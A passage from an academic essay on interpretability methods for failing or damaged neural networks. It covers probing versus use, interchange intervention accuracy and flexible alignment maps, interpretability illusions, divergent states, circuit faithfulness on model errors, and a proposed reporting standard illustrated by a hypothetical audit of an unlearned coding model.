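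*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this criterion out, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its purposes. Even if the criterion is unnecessary for defining representation, A and B show that it helps locate a fault.

The use test is harder to apply to damaged networks, because it depends on the output getting worse. Harding notes that it is unclear how much worse to expect the output to get when the model was already failing.

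Geiger and colleagues hold that an internal state gets its content from its causal role in an algorithm, including its effects. They also think a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a child who solves the pairs task by judging whether each pair matches should also solve it when arrows replace the faces. Such a prediction requires the system itself to get from the new inputs to the right internal state. A variable that nothing downstream uses can't support this kind of prediction, even if an outsider can easily decode it.

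### The case for a disposition

Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, one could say that a representation contains a variable if changing the variable would reliably change the output of an attached simple readout in the right way. This would hold even if nothing in the network used the variable.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing only requires carrying information, nothing in particular prevents language models from representing the world. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to one task, as Harding does, makes the resulting claims less general and so less explanatory. PolarBERT supports this objection. Training the second head changed none of its vectors, so it would be odd to say that the model began to represent brightness and noise when that training finished.

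The difficulty is what to count as simple. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because the aim is to estimate the mutual information between the representation and the property. But processing an input cannot add information about it, so for any property Z that belongs to the input,

I(Z; h(x)) ≤ I(Z; x).

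By this measure, the raw input represents every such property at least as well as any layer. A photograph would represent a bird's species as well as a trained classifier's last layer does. A disposition therefore has to be defined relative to a limited class of readouts, just as *Conditional probing* (2021) measures information relative to a chosen family of probes. Even then, the untrained and never-learned networks are still needed as controls.

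The unused disposition of h₃ in network B explains nothing about what B does, as someone who insists on use can object. But it does explain why restoring two weights after h₃ would repair B but would not help A.

### A network without its classifier

Deleting the step that computes y in the intact XOR-AND network leaves the values p and q in place, but they no longer affect anything.

By Harding's criteria, the network no longer represents p for this task. A probe can decode p, but the network has no output left that could get better or worse. Geiger and colleagues' account gives a similar result. The remaining layers still implement a shorter algorithm that stops at p and q, but p has no effects in it, so p does not meet the requirement of being used.

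A defender of the use requirement might appeal to past use instead. Harding draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who ties representation to behaviour that learning or selection has stabilised. Training shaped p to serve the deleted step, so p might keep its status, much as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. This argument would not apply to a variable that no readout had ever used.

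On the dispositional view, the network still represents p, because a new threshold on p + q would restore every answer and the right result for every swap. If someone instead deletes the last step of the x₁ network, that network does not represent p on this view either.

The dispositional verdict is more useful for finding damage, because it distinguishes a network that needs only a new classifier from one that needs retraining. The use-based verdict is the same for both, because neither network still has an output. But the dispositional verdict depends on which classifier is fitted. If PolarBERT lost both its heads and an engineer refitted only the direction head, the bright-clean variable would have no effect, although a refitted uncertainty head would depend on it.

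## High interchange scores that do not show a mechanism

Experimenters often train a new alignment map when they test a damaged network. This training can produce a high IIA even if the variable is gone, because a flexible enough map can itself compute the variable from whatever information the network still holds.

### A network without XOR

Another faulty network for the XOR-AND task stores the raw inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, and its readout outputs 1 if the third stored value is at least 0.5. The network therefore always outputs x₃, which is correct for six of the eight inputs. It never compares x₁ with x₂, so it doesn't compute p.

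Now suppose the alignment map can be any invertible function. If we number the inputs from 0 to 7, we can choose a map that turns the stored state of input n into (n, n, 0). The experimenter claims that the first coordinate stands for p. Swapping that coordinate from source s into base b gives (s, b, 0). If b and s are different inputs, no input produces this combination, so we can choose an inverse map that sends it to the state (100 + s, b, a), where a is the algorithm's answer to that swap. The readout uses only the third value, so the network outputs a.

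All 56 swaps between different inputs now succeed. In the other eight, base and source are the same, so the network gives its ordinary answer, which is right six times. IIA is 62 out of 64, or 97 per cent. The map works as a lookup table and contains the only XOR in the experiment.

A rotation can't do this, because the state after a rotated swap is a linear blend of the two inputs. Flipping every bit of both inputs therefore changes the third value from t to 1 − t and reverses the network's output. We can pair each swap whose base has x₃ = 1 with its flipped version. The algorithm outputs p for one and 0 for the other, where p is the source's value. If p is 1, the network can match both outputs. If p is 0, the algorithm outputs 0 for both, but the network's two outputs differ, so at least one is wrong. This limits IIA to 48 out of 64, or 75 per cent, the same score as a swap that changes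 nothing.

### Why any network fits any algorithm

The theorem that Sutter and colleagues prove generalises the lookup table. It has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
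5. The network solves the task.

The proof uses the fact that inputs and swaps can produce only countably many states, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values, so some map gives every state a different value on each coordinate. A single coordinate then identifies the whole state, as n did above, and so determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. When a swap creates a combination that no ordinary run produces, the inverse map can send it to an unused state that leads to the algorithm's answer. An unused state is always available because a small enough change to a state with a clear winning output leaves the winner the same. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer.

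The theorem's fifth condition excludes networks that fail their task, but the XOR example shows that this gives little protection. The only failures the map could not prevent were two swaps of an input with itself, and such swaps become a negligible share of all pairs as the number of inputs grows.

The second condition matters more for damaged networks. In the x₁ network, inputs that differ only in x₂ share a state, so no map can recover p from it, and IIA cannot exceed 75 per cent however flexible the map is. Damage to a large trained network will rarely remove a distinction so completely. If two inputs still produce slightly different vectors, an unrestricted map can use the difference, even if it is far too small for the network's later layers to use. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct,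 so a network can meet this condition without having learned anything.

### High scores in untrained networks

A proof that a map exists does not show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could by using reversible neural networks, which are flexible but easy to invert, as alignment maps. Their first task was the pairs task with random vectors as objects, which a network with three layers of 16 units performed with over 99 per cent accuracy.

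With rotations, Sutter and colleagues found much the same pattern as Geiger and colleagues. Scores for the algorithms that judge whether pairs match were much lower in the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. This removed the contrast between layers, which had been the evidence for where the network stores these variables. Scores for the first object's identity stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network does encode the identity, and that their map was too small to isolate it.

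They then applied flexible maps to a network with random weights. The best of five runs had an IIA of over 80 per cent on the algorithm that compares both pairs, although the network had not been trained.

Sutter and colleagues found more extreme results in language models. They used the name-completion task on which Senthil Kumar tested GPT-2, where "Tom gave the ball to" should continue with the name of the other person mentioned. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

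Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, but with a flexible map, IIA was 100 per cent for untrained models of every size. An untrained model's later layers are random but still compute a fixed function, and training the map amounts to searching for states from which that function produces the required name. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before it, so IIA with this map did not rank trained models above untrained ones. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these models' states become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

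The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer map, its interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, even before then. An experimenter who saw only these scores would conclude that the model had used the algorithm from the start.

IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The map had evidently learned something specific to the training names, so it failed on new ones, much as the lookup table has no entry for new inputs. Ordinary held-out sentences did not reveal this because they used the same names in new combinations.

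### What linear maps can still show

Rotations gave more sensible results on the same model. IIA was low early in training, rose roughly with the model's accuracy, and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify inferring from this pattern that the model stores the variable linearly, though they find the inference tempting. They also found that IIA with a rotation was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation may learn part of the task.

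"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" describes a problem in choosing the map between a network's representations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. A linear map will miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if the map is unrestricted, a perfect interchange score is not evidence of a mechanism. There is no accepted principle for how much flexibility to allow between these extremes. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and did not resolve it.

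*Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses only linear maps, citing the theorem as the reason. It also measures a floor for the scores by swapping random subspaces of the same size. The table gives the floor and the published DAS scores, each at its best layer, for two variables: the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question and the carry in a two-digit sum.

| Variable | Model | Random subspace | DAS |
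| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the right option | Gemma-2 2B | 33% | 93% |
| Position of the right option | Llama-3.1 8B | 33% | 91% |
| Carry | Gemma-2 2B | 26% | 35% |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 8B | 26% | 65% |

The position scores are far above the floor, but the carry score in Gemma is only nine points above it. The floor only measures how well swapping a random subspace works in a trained network, whereas Sutter and colleagues' result concerns maps trained on arbitrary networks. A random subspace is untrained and can't have learned to compute anything, so the floor can't rule out that a trained map performs the computation instead of the network.

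Transfer to new conditions is stronger evidence of a mechanism. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* froze subspaces trained on questions with letter-labelled options, then tested them on other labels. With lowercase letters, every learned subspace scored 100 per cent. When only the source question used digits, the model chose the source's position in 92 to 96 per cent of swaps. A map that had memorised particular labels should have failed here, as the flexible map did with new names.

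When only the base question had digits, the rate was 45 to 49 per cent, although the model answered 95 per cent of digit-labelled questions correctly. The paper attributes this to the model relying on more than this subspace for such questions. A linear map can therefore find a real variable without finding everything the model uses to answer.

### Swaps that act through dormant directions

A linear map can also give a high score for the wrong reason. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned of what they called an interpretability illusion, in which a swap works through part of a network that has no effect in ordinary runs. Their example is a network that copies a number x:

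H₁ = x, H₂ = 0, H₃ = x, output = 2H₂ + H₃

H₁ varies with the input, but the output does not depend on it. H₂ would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. H₃ copies the input to the output.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Swapping H₃ changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Another option is to swap along the diagonal between H₁ and H₂. The source's H₁ is 4 higher than the base's, and projecting this difference onto the diagonal adds 2 to each of H₁ and H₂. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. Both swaps give the correct output for every base and source, so both have a perfect IIA. But in the diagonal swap, H₃ still holds the base's 1, and the change in output comes entirely from H₂.

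This is a particular risk in damaged networks. If we delete the weight from H₃ to the output, the network outputs 0 whatever x is, but the diagonal swap still changes the output from 0 to 4. Someone who measured only whether the swap had an effect might conclude that the network still used x.

Makelov and colleagues proposed a test to detect high interchange scores that do not show a mechanism. They split the swapped direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that does not, then repeat the swap with only the first part. If the effect is then much smaller, they call the original result an illusion.

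*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to H₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine. Only 20 per cent of the effect remained, with an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject H₃ too.

That figure depends on whether we rescale the part of a direction that the output reads to length 1. This part is shorter than the whole direction, and the calculation does not rescale it. The same calculation for the diagonal direction leaves 40 per cent of the effect, so the dormant route does better on the test than the real one. If we rescale both shortened vectors to length 1, they become the same vector, and swapping along it gives exactly 5. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two routes in this example, which supports the reply's main objection to the test.

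The reply goes further and rejects the word "illusion". It argues that activity in a real network will normally vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so effects of this kind are simply facts about distributed representations. I find this less convincing for the diagonal swap, which does show what the network would do if H₂ were not 0, but not how it copies numbers when nobody intervenes.

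The two sides also disagree about whether this happens in real language models. Makelov and colleagues looked for a single direction in GPT-2 that encodes which of two names comes first, using the same kind of sentence as Sutter and colleagues. Wu and colleagues point out that swaps inside the model's feed-forward layers had an IIA between 0.0 and 4.2 per cent, while the model's accuracy on the task was 91.6 per cent, and they read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much a swap reduced the gap between the two names' logits, which can shrink a lot without the other name's logit becoming the larger one.

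The copying network proves that dormant directions can produce high IIAs, but the GPT-2 experiment is poor evidence that they do so in practice. Its score of 4.2 per cent is too low for anyone to think they had found the variable.

### States that the network never enters

Without an intervention, every state of the copying network has the form (x, 0, x), so neither (1, 0, 5) nor (3, 2, 1) occurs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states divergent and shows that they are hard to avoid. If a network's states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc. Swapping coordinates can similarly produce states outside nearly every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes of the swapped coordinates.

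Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence in language models for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. All three moved the states away from their natural distribution.

Whether this divergence matters depends on the claim. The state (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in H₁, which the output ignores, so the divergence is harmless to the claim that H₃ carries the number. The state (3, 2, 1) also gives the right output, so it is harmless to the claim that the network as a whole can output 5, but it is misleading if the claim is that H₂ helps to carry the number. More generally, Grant and colleagues say that a change that later layers cancel out may be harmless to claims about the whole computation but not to claims about its parts.

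Their example of a harmful case has four inputs and three ReLU units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5), u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5), u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above 0 and "B" otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. The natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), neither of which activates any of the three. No natural state activates u₃.

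To turn a B into an A, an experimenter might add the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to A as intended. But u₁ and u₂ are both 0, and the whole change comes from u₃, which plays no part in any natural A.

Such a side effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which depends on u₃ and on a separate context signal. After the same edit, the network answers A if the signal is below 0.75 and C if it is above. In an ordinary run, the signal would have to exceed 1.25 to produce C. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would therefore miss the side effect.

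As a remedy, they penalise divergence while training the alignment map. For each swap, they average natural states that have the variable values the algorithm predicts, and call the result h_CL. Grant had used the same idea earlier for comparisons in which researchers can record one network's activity but cannot intervene on it. If ĥ is the swapped state, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL),

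and training minimises the usual DAS loss plus this penalty times a chosen weight. In a repeat of the Alpaca price-tagging experiment, small weights reduced the divergence without reducing IIA.

A modified penalty, applied only to the subspaces that represent variables, also worked without the DAS loss in a small artificial task with ten classes. It reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was over 99 per cent with or without the penalty. When maps were trained on some of the classes and tested on the others, those trained with the penalty did better. A map's divergence in training accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in its IIA on the new classes. So two maps with practically the same IIA can differ in how well they generalise, and divergence helps to predict which will generalise better.

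Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to recognise harmful cases. In their own ReLU example, the penalty would pull swapped states towards the average of the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This average is not itself a natural state, and it activates no unit, so the network wrongly answers B. Comparing each swapped state with individual natural states would avoid this.

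The penalty also partly limits what a flexible map can do. In the network without XOR, the lookup table could send each swapped state to a point next to a natural state with the desired output, so checking only for closeness to any natural state would not detect it. If each swapped state must instead be close to natural states with the predicted values of p and q, IIA falls from 97 to 75 per cent, the same as the network's accuracy. But if a network stores the raw inputs at this layer and correctly computes XOR later, a flexible map could meet this stricter requirement and still score 100 per cent for p, even though the network has not yet computed p at that layer.

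### Choosing a map for a damaged network

These results are another reason to rerun the old swaps before training any new map, using a rotation learned and frozen before the damage. That rotation cannot have adapted to the damage, whereas training a new map afterwards rewards any way of turning the remaining information into right answers, which is how untrained Pythia models scored 100 per cent.

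If an alignment map is too flexible, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can stay high after a network is damaged, even when the map is learned on the intact network and then held fixed. For example, a lookup table could send every swapped state to a remote region that no input reaches. If the damage changed the readout's output for ordinary states but not for states in that region, the network's accuracy would collapse while IIA stayed high. A rotation leaves less room for this because each swapped state combines parts of two states from ordinary runs.

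If the fixed map fails and the experimenter has to learn a new one, the new map should be no more flexible than the old one, and it should be tested on values that were not in its training data, such as new names. The experimenter should also train the same kind of map, with the same data, on an untrained network of the same architecture. Only a score above this baseline can be evidence that something the damaged network learned has survived. With an eight-layer map on Pythia, the untrained network already scores 100 per cent, so the damaged network cannot score higher. As with refitted readouts, a network that had similar training but never learned the task is a stricter baseline.

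The labels used to train the new map also matter. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* compared subspaces for Gemma's answers to science questions, some trained on the correct answers and others on the model's own probabilities. In 111 test swaps, the model had answered the source question wrongly. Subspaces trained on the model's probabilities transferred its wrong answer in 86 per cent of these swaps, compared with 72 per cent for those trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers seems to push a map towards solving the task rather than capturing the model's own state. This effect should be stronger in a network that makes many errors.

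This procedure would miss a variable that the intact network stored non-linearly, because the rotation would fail even before the damage. For such a variable, the experimenter could record how flexible a map has to be to reach a given IIA, and check whether the damage changes the flexibility required. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, one- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only later in training, so the flexibility required partly reflects what the model has learned. But it is not a clean measure, because IIA with a four-layer map dipped at step 1,000, before the model could do the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the model was then predicting common words and mostly ignoring the context, which would make its later layers harder to steer, regardless of which variables its states contained.

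## What follows for interpretability methods

Interpretability methods can support claims that a variable can be decoded from the network's states, that the network uses it, or that it plays its role in a particular algorithm. When a network fails a task, the usual evidence for these claims rarely shows where the fault is.

| Method | What its usual evidence supports | What to add to locate a failure |
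| --- | --- | --- |
| Probing | The variable is decodable | The same probe on a network that never learned the task, and a swap of the variable |
| Activation patching | The network uses something at the site | The same swap through a repaired or refitted readout |
| Alignment search | The output follows the variable as the algorithm predicts | The old alignment map, the score of a swap with no effect, and a refitted readout |
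| Circuit discovery | The chosen components reproduce the output on average | Agreement with the network on its wrong answers |
| Comparing a pruned, fine-tuned or unlearned network with its original | Something has changed | The same swaps at the same site before and after, and an exchange of early and late layers between the two |

Probing has one advantage over patching, alignment search and circuit discovery in a failing network: its score doesn't depend on the network's own readout. Even with a working readout, a patch can have no effect because other components compensate for the change. Barez and colleagues list this compensation, known as the hydra effect, among the limits of patching that remain even when the researcher has found the right component.

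The last row of the table is the easiest case because the original network usually still exists, and its later layers can replace the suspect ones. But a fall in accuracy after unlearning does not by itself support any of the three claims. Some image classifiers still held information about a class after unlearning, even though they never predicted it.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. One assumption they list for activation patching is that the behavioural metric reflects the causal property of interest. Readout damage breaks this assumption. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section devoted to such assumptions, and eight wholly or partly conflated a score, such as faithfulness or alignment accuracy, with causal support. They picked the ten deliberately, so the counts don't show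 how common the problem is. A second audit of 30 papers adds less than it seems to, because its coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would not reveal a section in the main text.

### Analysing only correct answers

Researchers often discard the inputs that a model gets wrong before they look for a mechanism. The benchmark *MIB* does this in its tests of causal variables, and one of its school science questions shows why. The question asks how a tiger gets its stripes:

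| Prompt | Options in order | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | A. environment, B. food, C. offspring, D. parents | D |
| Counterfactual | D. food, H. parents, M. environment, E. offspring | H |

The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its label. Swapping in the position from the counterfactual prompt should make the model output B, the label of the second option in the base prompt. Swapping in the label should make it output H. If a swap does nothing, the model outputs D. The benchmark reports IIA for the best layer and averaged over layers.

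This reasoning only works if the model answers both prompts correctly. If it wrongly answered B to the base prompt, a position swap with no effect would give B and count as a success. If it wrongly chose the fourth option in the counterfactual prompt, a perfect position swap would carry over "fourth", produce D and count as a failure. *MIB* therefore removes every example for which the model gets the base prompt or any of the counterfactual prompts wrong.

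The filter makes some high scores automatic. Swapping the model's whole vector late in the network returns the model's ordinary answer to the source input, and the filter has already ensured that this answer is right. At the best layer, the whole swap transferred the answer label in 100 per cent of cases in both Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, while DAS scored 94 and 99 per cent respectively. The position variable is a better test because a whole swap should not pass it. On that variable, the whole swap scored 74 per cent in Gemma and 72 per cent in Llama at the best layer, while DAS scored 88 and 84 per cent.

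The filter can also remove much of the data. Gemma answers 79 per cent of the easy science questions correctly, but only 55 per cent when both the order and the labels of the options change, so the filter can keep at most 55 per cent of the examples.

Discarding the inputs a network gets wrong is a more serious problem when the network is damaged. In the XOR-AND task, the x₁ network has lost p and is right on six of eight inputs. If we keep only swaps between those six, its IIA for p rises from 75 to 89 per cent (32 of 36), because the two discarded inputs were the ones that revealed the fault. The OR network still has p, but its IIA stays at 50 per cent (8 of 16). Filtering therefore increases the lead of the network that lost p. If a network gets every input wrong, filtering leaves no inputs to study.

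Whether an answer counts as wrong also depends on how the experimenter reads it. On the name-completion task, Llama-3.1 8B is right 71 per cent of the time when it can produce any token, and 100 per cent of the time when the experimenter only compares the scores of the two names. A filter based on the first measure would discard 29 per cent of the prompts, even though the model scores the right name higher on all of them. The discarded prompts would be a good place to look for a readout problem. *MIB* mentions explaining failures as a possible extension.

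### Circuits that get right what the model gets wrong

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. To test one, researchers replace the activity outside it, for example with averages, and check whether the output survives. The usual score is faithfulness,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is how strongly the output favours the right answer, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything replaced.

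A circuit's score f can exceed 1 if the circuit does the task better than the network. *MIB* therefore reports two numbers over a range of circuit sizes. The first is the average of f, which is higher for circuits that do the task better, and the second is the average distance of f from 1, which is lower for circuits that behave more like the network. For GPT-2 small on name completion, the best method reached 2.30 on the first number. Its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the whole model did, so they are a poor basis for studying the model's mistakes.

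Even an average faithfulness close to 1 can hide this problem. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked how often circuits gave the same answer as the model, separating prompts the model got right from those it got wrong. On name completion, with activations outside the circuit replaced by averages, four circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of its right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its wrong ones. The circuit researchers had found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the model's errors. It chose the right name on the other prompts the model got wrong, since there were only two names to choose from.

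Part of the gap may arise because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes their answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins. The gap persisted for name completion in every setting but shrank or disappeared in several settings for other tasks. For a small circuit in Llama on hard science questions, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0 to 46.7 per cent after matching margins, below the 54.9 per cent for wrong answers.

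They then added attention heads at particular positions to the hand-made circuit and tested it on 26,000 fresh prompts, 225 of which the full model got wrong. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of those errors, up from 14.2 per cent, while its agreement with the full model on right answers fell by only 0.41 points. In one traced case, the error started before the name-mover heads, which write the answer. The restored heads changed the name-mover heads' queries, so the circuit wrongly produced "Courtney" instead of "Sara", as the full model does.

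A circuit can reproduce a model's errors without showing where they arise. Shifting a circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors as some of the other repairs Zhang and colleagues tried, but explained none of them. The 63 additions did better than both such a shift and random additions of similar size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a related problem in choosing between circuits of equal size, where the one with the higher faithfulness score can reproduce the intact model less well.

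### Predicting which answers will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a variable found on ordinary prompts could predict if Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a new prompt correctly, including prompts unlike those used to find the variable. They proposed two methods for making this prediction.

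Counterfactual simulation starts from prompts that the model has answered correctly. The experimenter runs the model on the new prompt, takes the part of its state that holds the variable, and inserts it into the model's runs on several of those prompts. The score is how often, or how strongly, the model then gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The method needs no wrong answers for training, but each prediction requires several extra runs of the model.

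Value probing takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier on verified prompts to predict the variable's value from the same part of the state. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. This score is low if the state lies between two values or far from all of them.

One baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own output. Another was a probe trained directly on examples of right and wrong answers, usually at the last token of the prompt. The scores below are AUROCs on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

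On prompts like those used to find the variables, counterfactual simulation did better on some tasks and worse on others. It scored 0.999 on name completion, against 0.935 for the best confidence score. But it scored below the last-token probe on price tagging, with 0.907 against 0.955, and slightly below confidence on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, with 0.785 against 0.810.

The differences were larger when the prompts changed. The table gives one change for each of the five tasks, with the best of four confidence scores:

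| Task and change | Model accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Probe on the causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price tagging, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Name completion, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Facts about cities, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
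| MMLU, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Instruction following (UnlearnHP), rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes tested and raised the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier baselines. On the last two tasks, probing the causal variable did no better than probing the last token, perhaps because the two locations coincide, so the gain on those tasks came from the swaps rather than from locating the causal variable.

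This is good evidence that causal structure and accuracy are related across individual inputs. The model's answer is more likely to be right when the variable's state has its usual effect in other prompts. But the score doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from the representation or the readout. The kind of fault it can detect also depends on whether the variable's expected value comes from the model's own answer or from the new prompt, and Huang and colleagues allow either.

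The expected value can come from the model's answer or from the prompt, and each version of the method misses a different kind of error. If the state clearly holds the wrong value and the model answers accordingly, every swap will agree with the model's answer, so the first version will wrongly predict that the answer is correct. The second version will detect the error because the swaps will disagree with the value from the prompt. If the state holds the right value but later layers misread it in this one prompt, only the first version will detect the error, because the swaps will give a different answer from the model's. An experimenter who knows the right values could therefore run both versions on the same wrong answers to separate the two kinds of fault.

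Huang and colleagues also compared IIA with AUROC across locations. Locations with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, until IIA came close to 1. Some early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues say this is likely because the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. If so, the model still computes them when it answers incorrectly, and studying only correct answers would have hidden this.

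### Scoring competence apart from performance

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, tried to give language models a separate score for each. Their competence score is an adaptation of IIA:

competence = average of S( M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)) ).

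Here M is the model, G is a causal model of the task, do(z) sets properties in the representation to chosen values, and S is the similarity of the resulting predictions. The experimenter trains a probe for a property and adjusts the vector until the probe's output changes to a different value, instead of copying a state from another input.

The study tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on 14 kinds of word relation. Some prompts ask for a category, such as "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light". In a competent model, removing the "is a" relation from the final vector should completely change the words predicted for these prompts, and removing any of the other 13 relations should change nothing. The new predictions are compared with the model's earlier ones, not with the right answers. A fault that consistently swapped output words could therefore make accuracy collapse without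 changing competence.

BERT and RoBERTa had almost identical accuracy (0.3099 and 0.3094) but different competence (0.381 and 0.334). Both competence scores are well above the baseline Davies and colleagues use, a model whose predictions always change completely, which would score 1/14, or about 0.07.

If no intervention had any effect, 13 of the 14 predictions would be right, for a score of 0.93. A readout that ignored the vector would get the same score. Both models score far below this, and a weaker intervention could raise their scores without any change in what they have learned. Scoring a model against its own predictions is useful for damaged networks, but this version needs to count the relation that should matter separately from the 13 that should not.

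### A reporting standard

Anyone who claims that a failing network has kept or lost a causal structure should report six things:

1. **Task accuracy**, before and after the failure, and how the network had to give its answer.
2. **Site**, meaning the layer, the token positions and the place of the cut between representation and readout.
3. **Alignment map class**, such as a rotation, and whether the map was learned before or after the failure.
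4. **IIA with its baseline**, including the score of a swap that has no effect and, for a newly trained map, its score on a network that never learned the task.
5. **Result with a refitted readout**, both accuracy and IIA, with the readout's capacity and the same controls.
6. **Result on errors**, stating whether the input that the network got wrong was the base or the source.

In a hypothetical audit, a developer fine-tunes a coding model so that it no longer recognises unsafe memory writes, and the model then fails a test of this ability. Each test program writes once to an array. The write is unsafe if its index is outside the array (p) and the program reaches the write (q). Half the programs are unsafe. The auditors also have the original model, and they choose swaps of p so that half should change the answer.

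| Line of the report | Invented result | Conclusion it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task accuracy | 94% before, 51% after | The model no longer gives the right answers to this test |
| Site | Last token, after layer 20 of 32 | The results below concern this vector and the 12 layers after it |
| Alignment map class | A rotation learned on the original model, then frozen | The map cannot have adapted to the fine-tuned model |
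| IIA for p | 90% before, 52% after; 50% for a swap with no effect | p at this site no longer has its predicted effect on the answer; it may be gone, moved or misread |
| Refitted linear readout | Accuracy 88%, IIA 85%; in a model that never learned the task, 62% and 56% | p is still at the site in a usable form, so much of the fault lies after layer 20 |
| Errors | With wrongly answered programs as sources, 81% of the swaps that should change the answer do so through the new readout; 6% for a random subspace | p usually had the right value even when the model's answer was wrong |

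With only the first line, the developer could say that the ability was gone, and nobody could contradict it. The fourth line seems to support the developer, and many papers would stop there. But the fifth line shows that someone with access to the weights could restore much of the ability by training one small classifier, without teaching the model anything about memory.

The auditors could not say that the fine-tuned model uses p, since its own answers barely change with p. They would also need to swap q before saying that the whole algorithm survived. If the refitted readout had scored only 62 per cent, like the model that never learned the task, they would have no evidence that p survived at this site, and would have to try a new map, other layers and other tokens before reporting p as lost.
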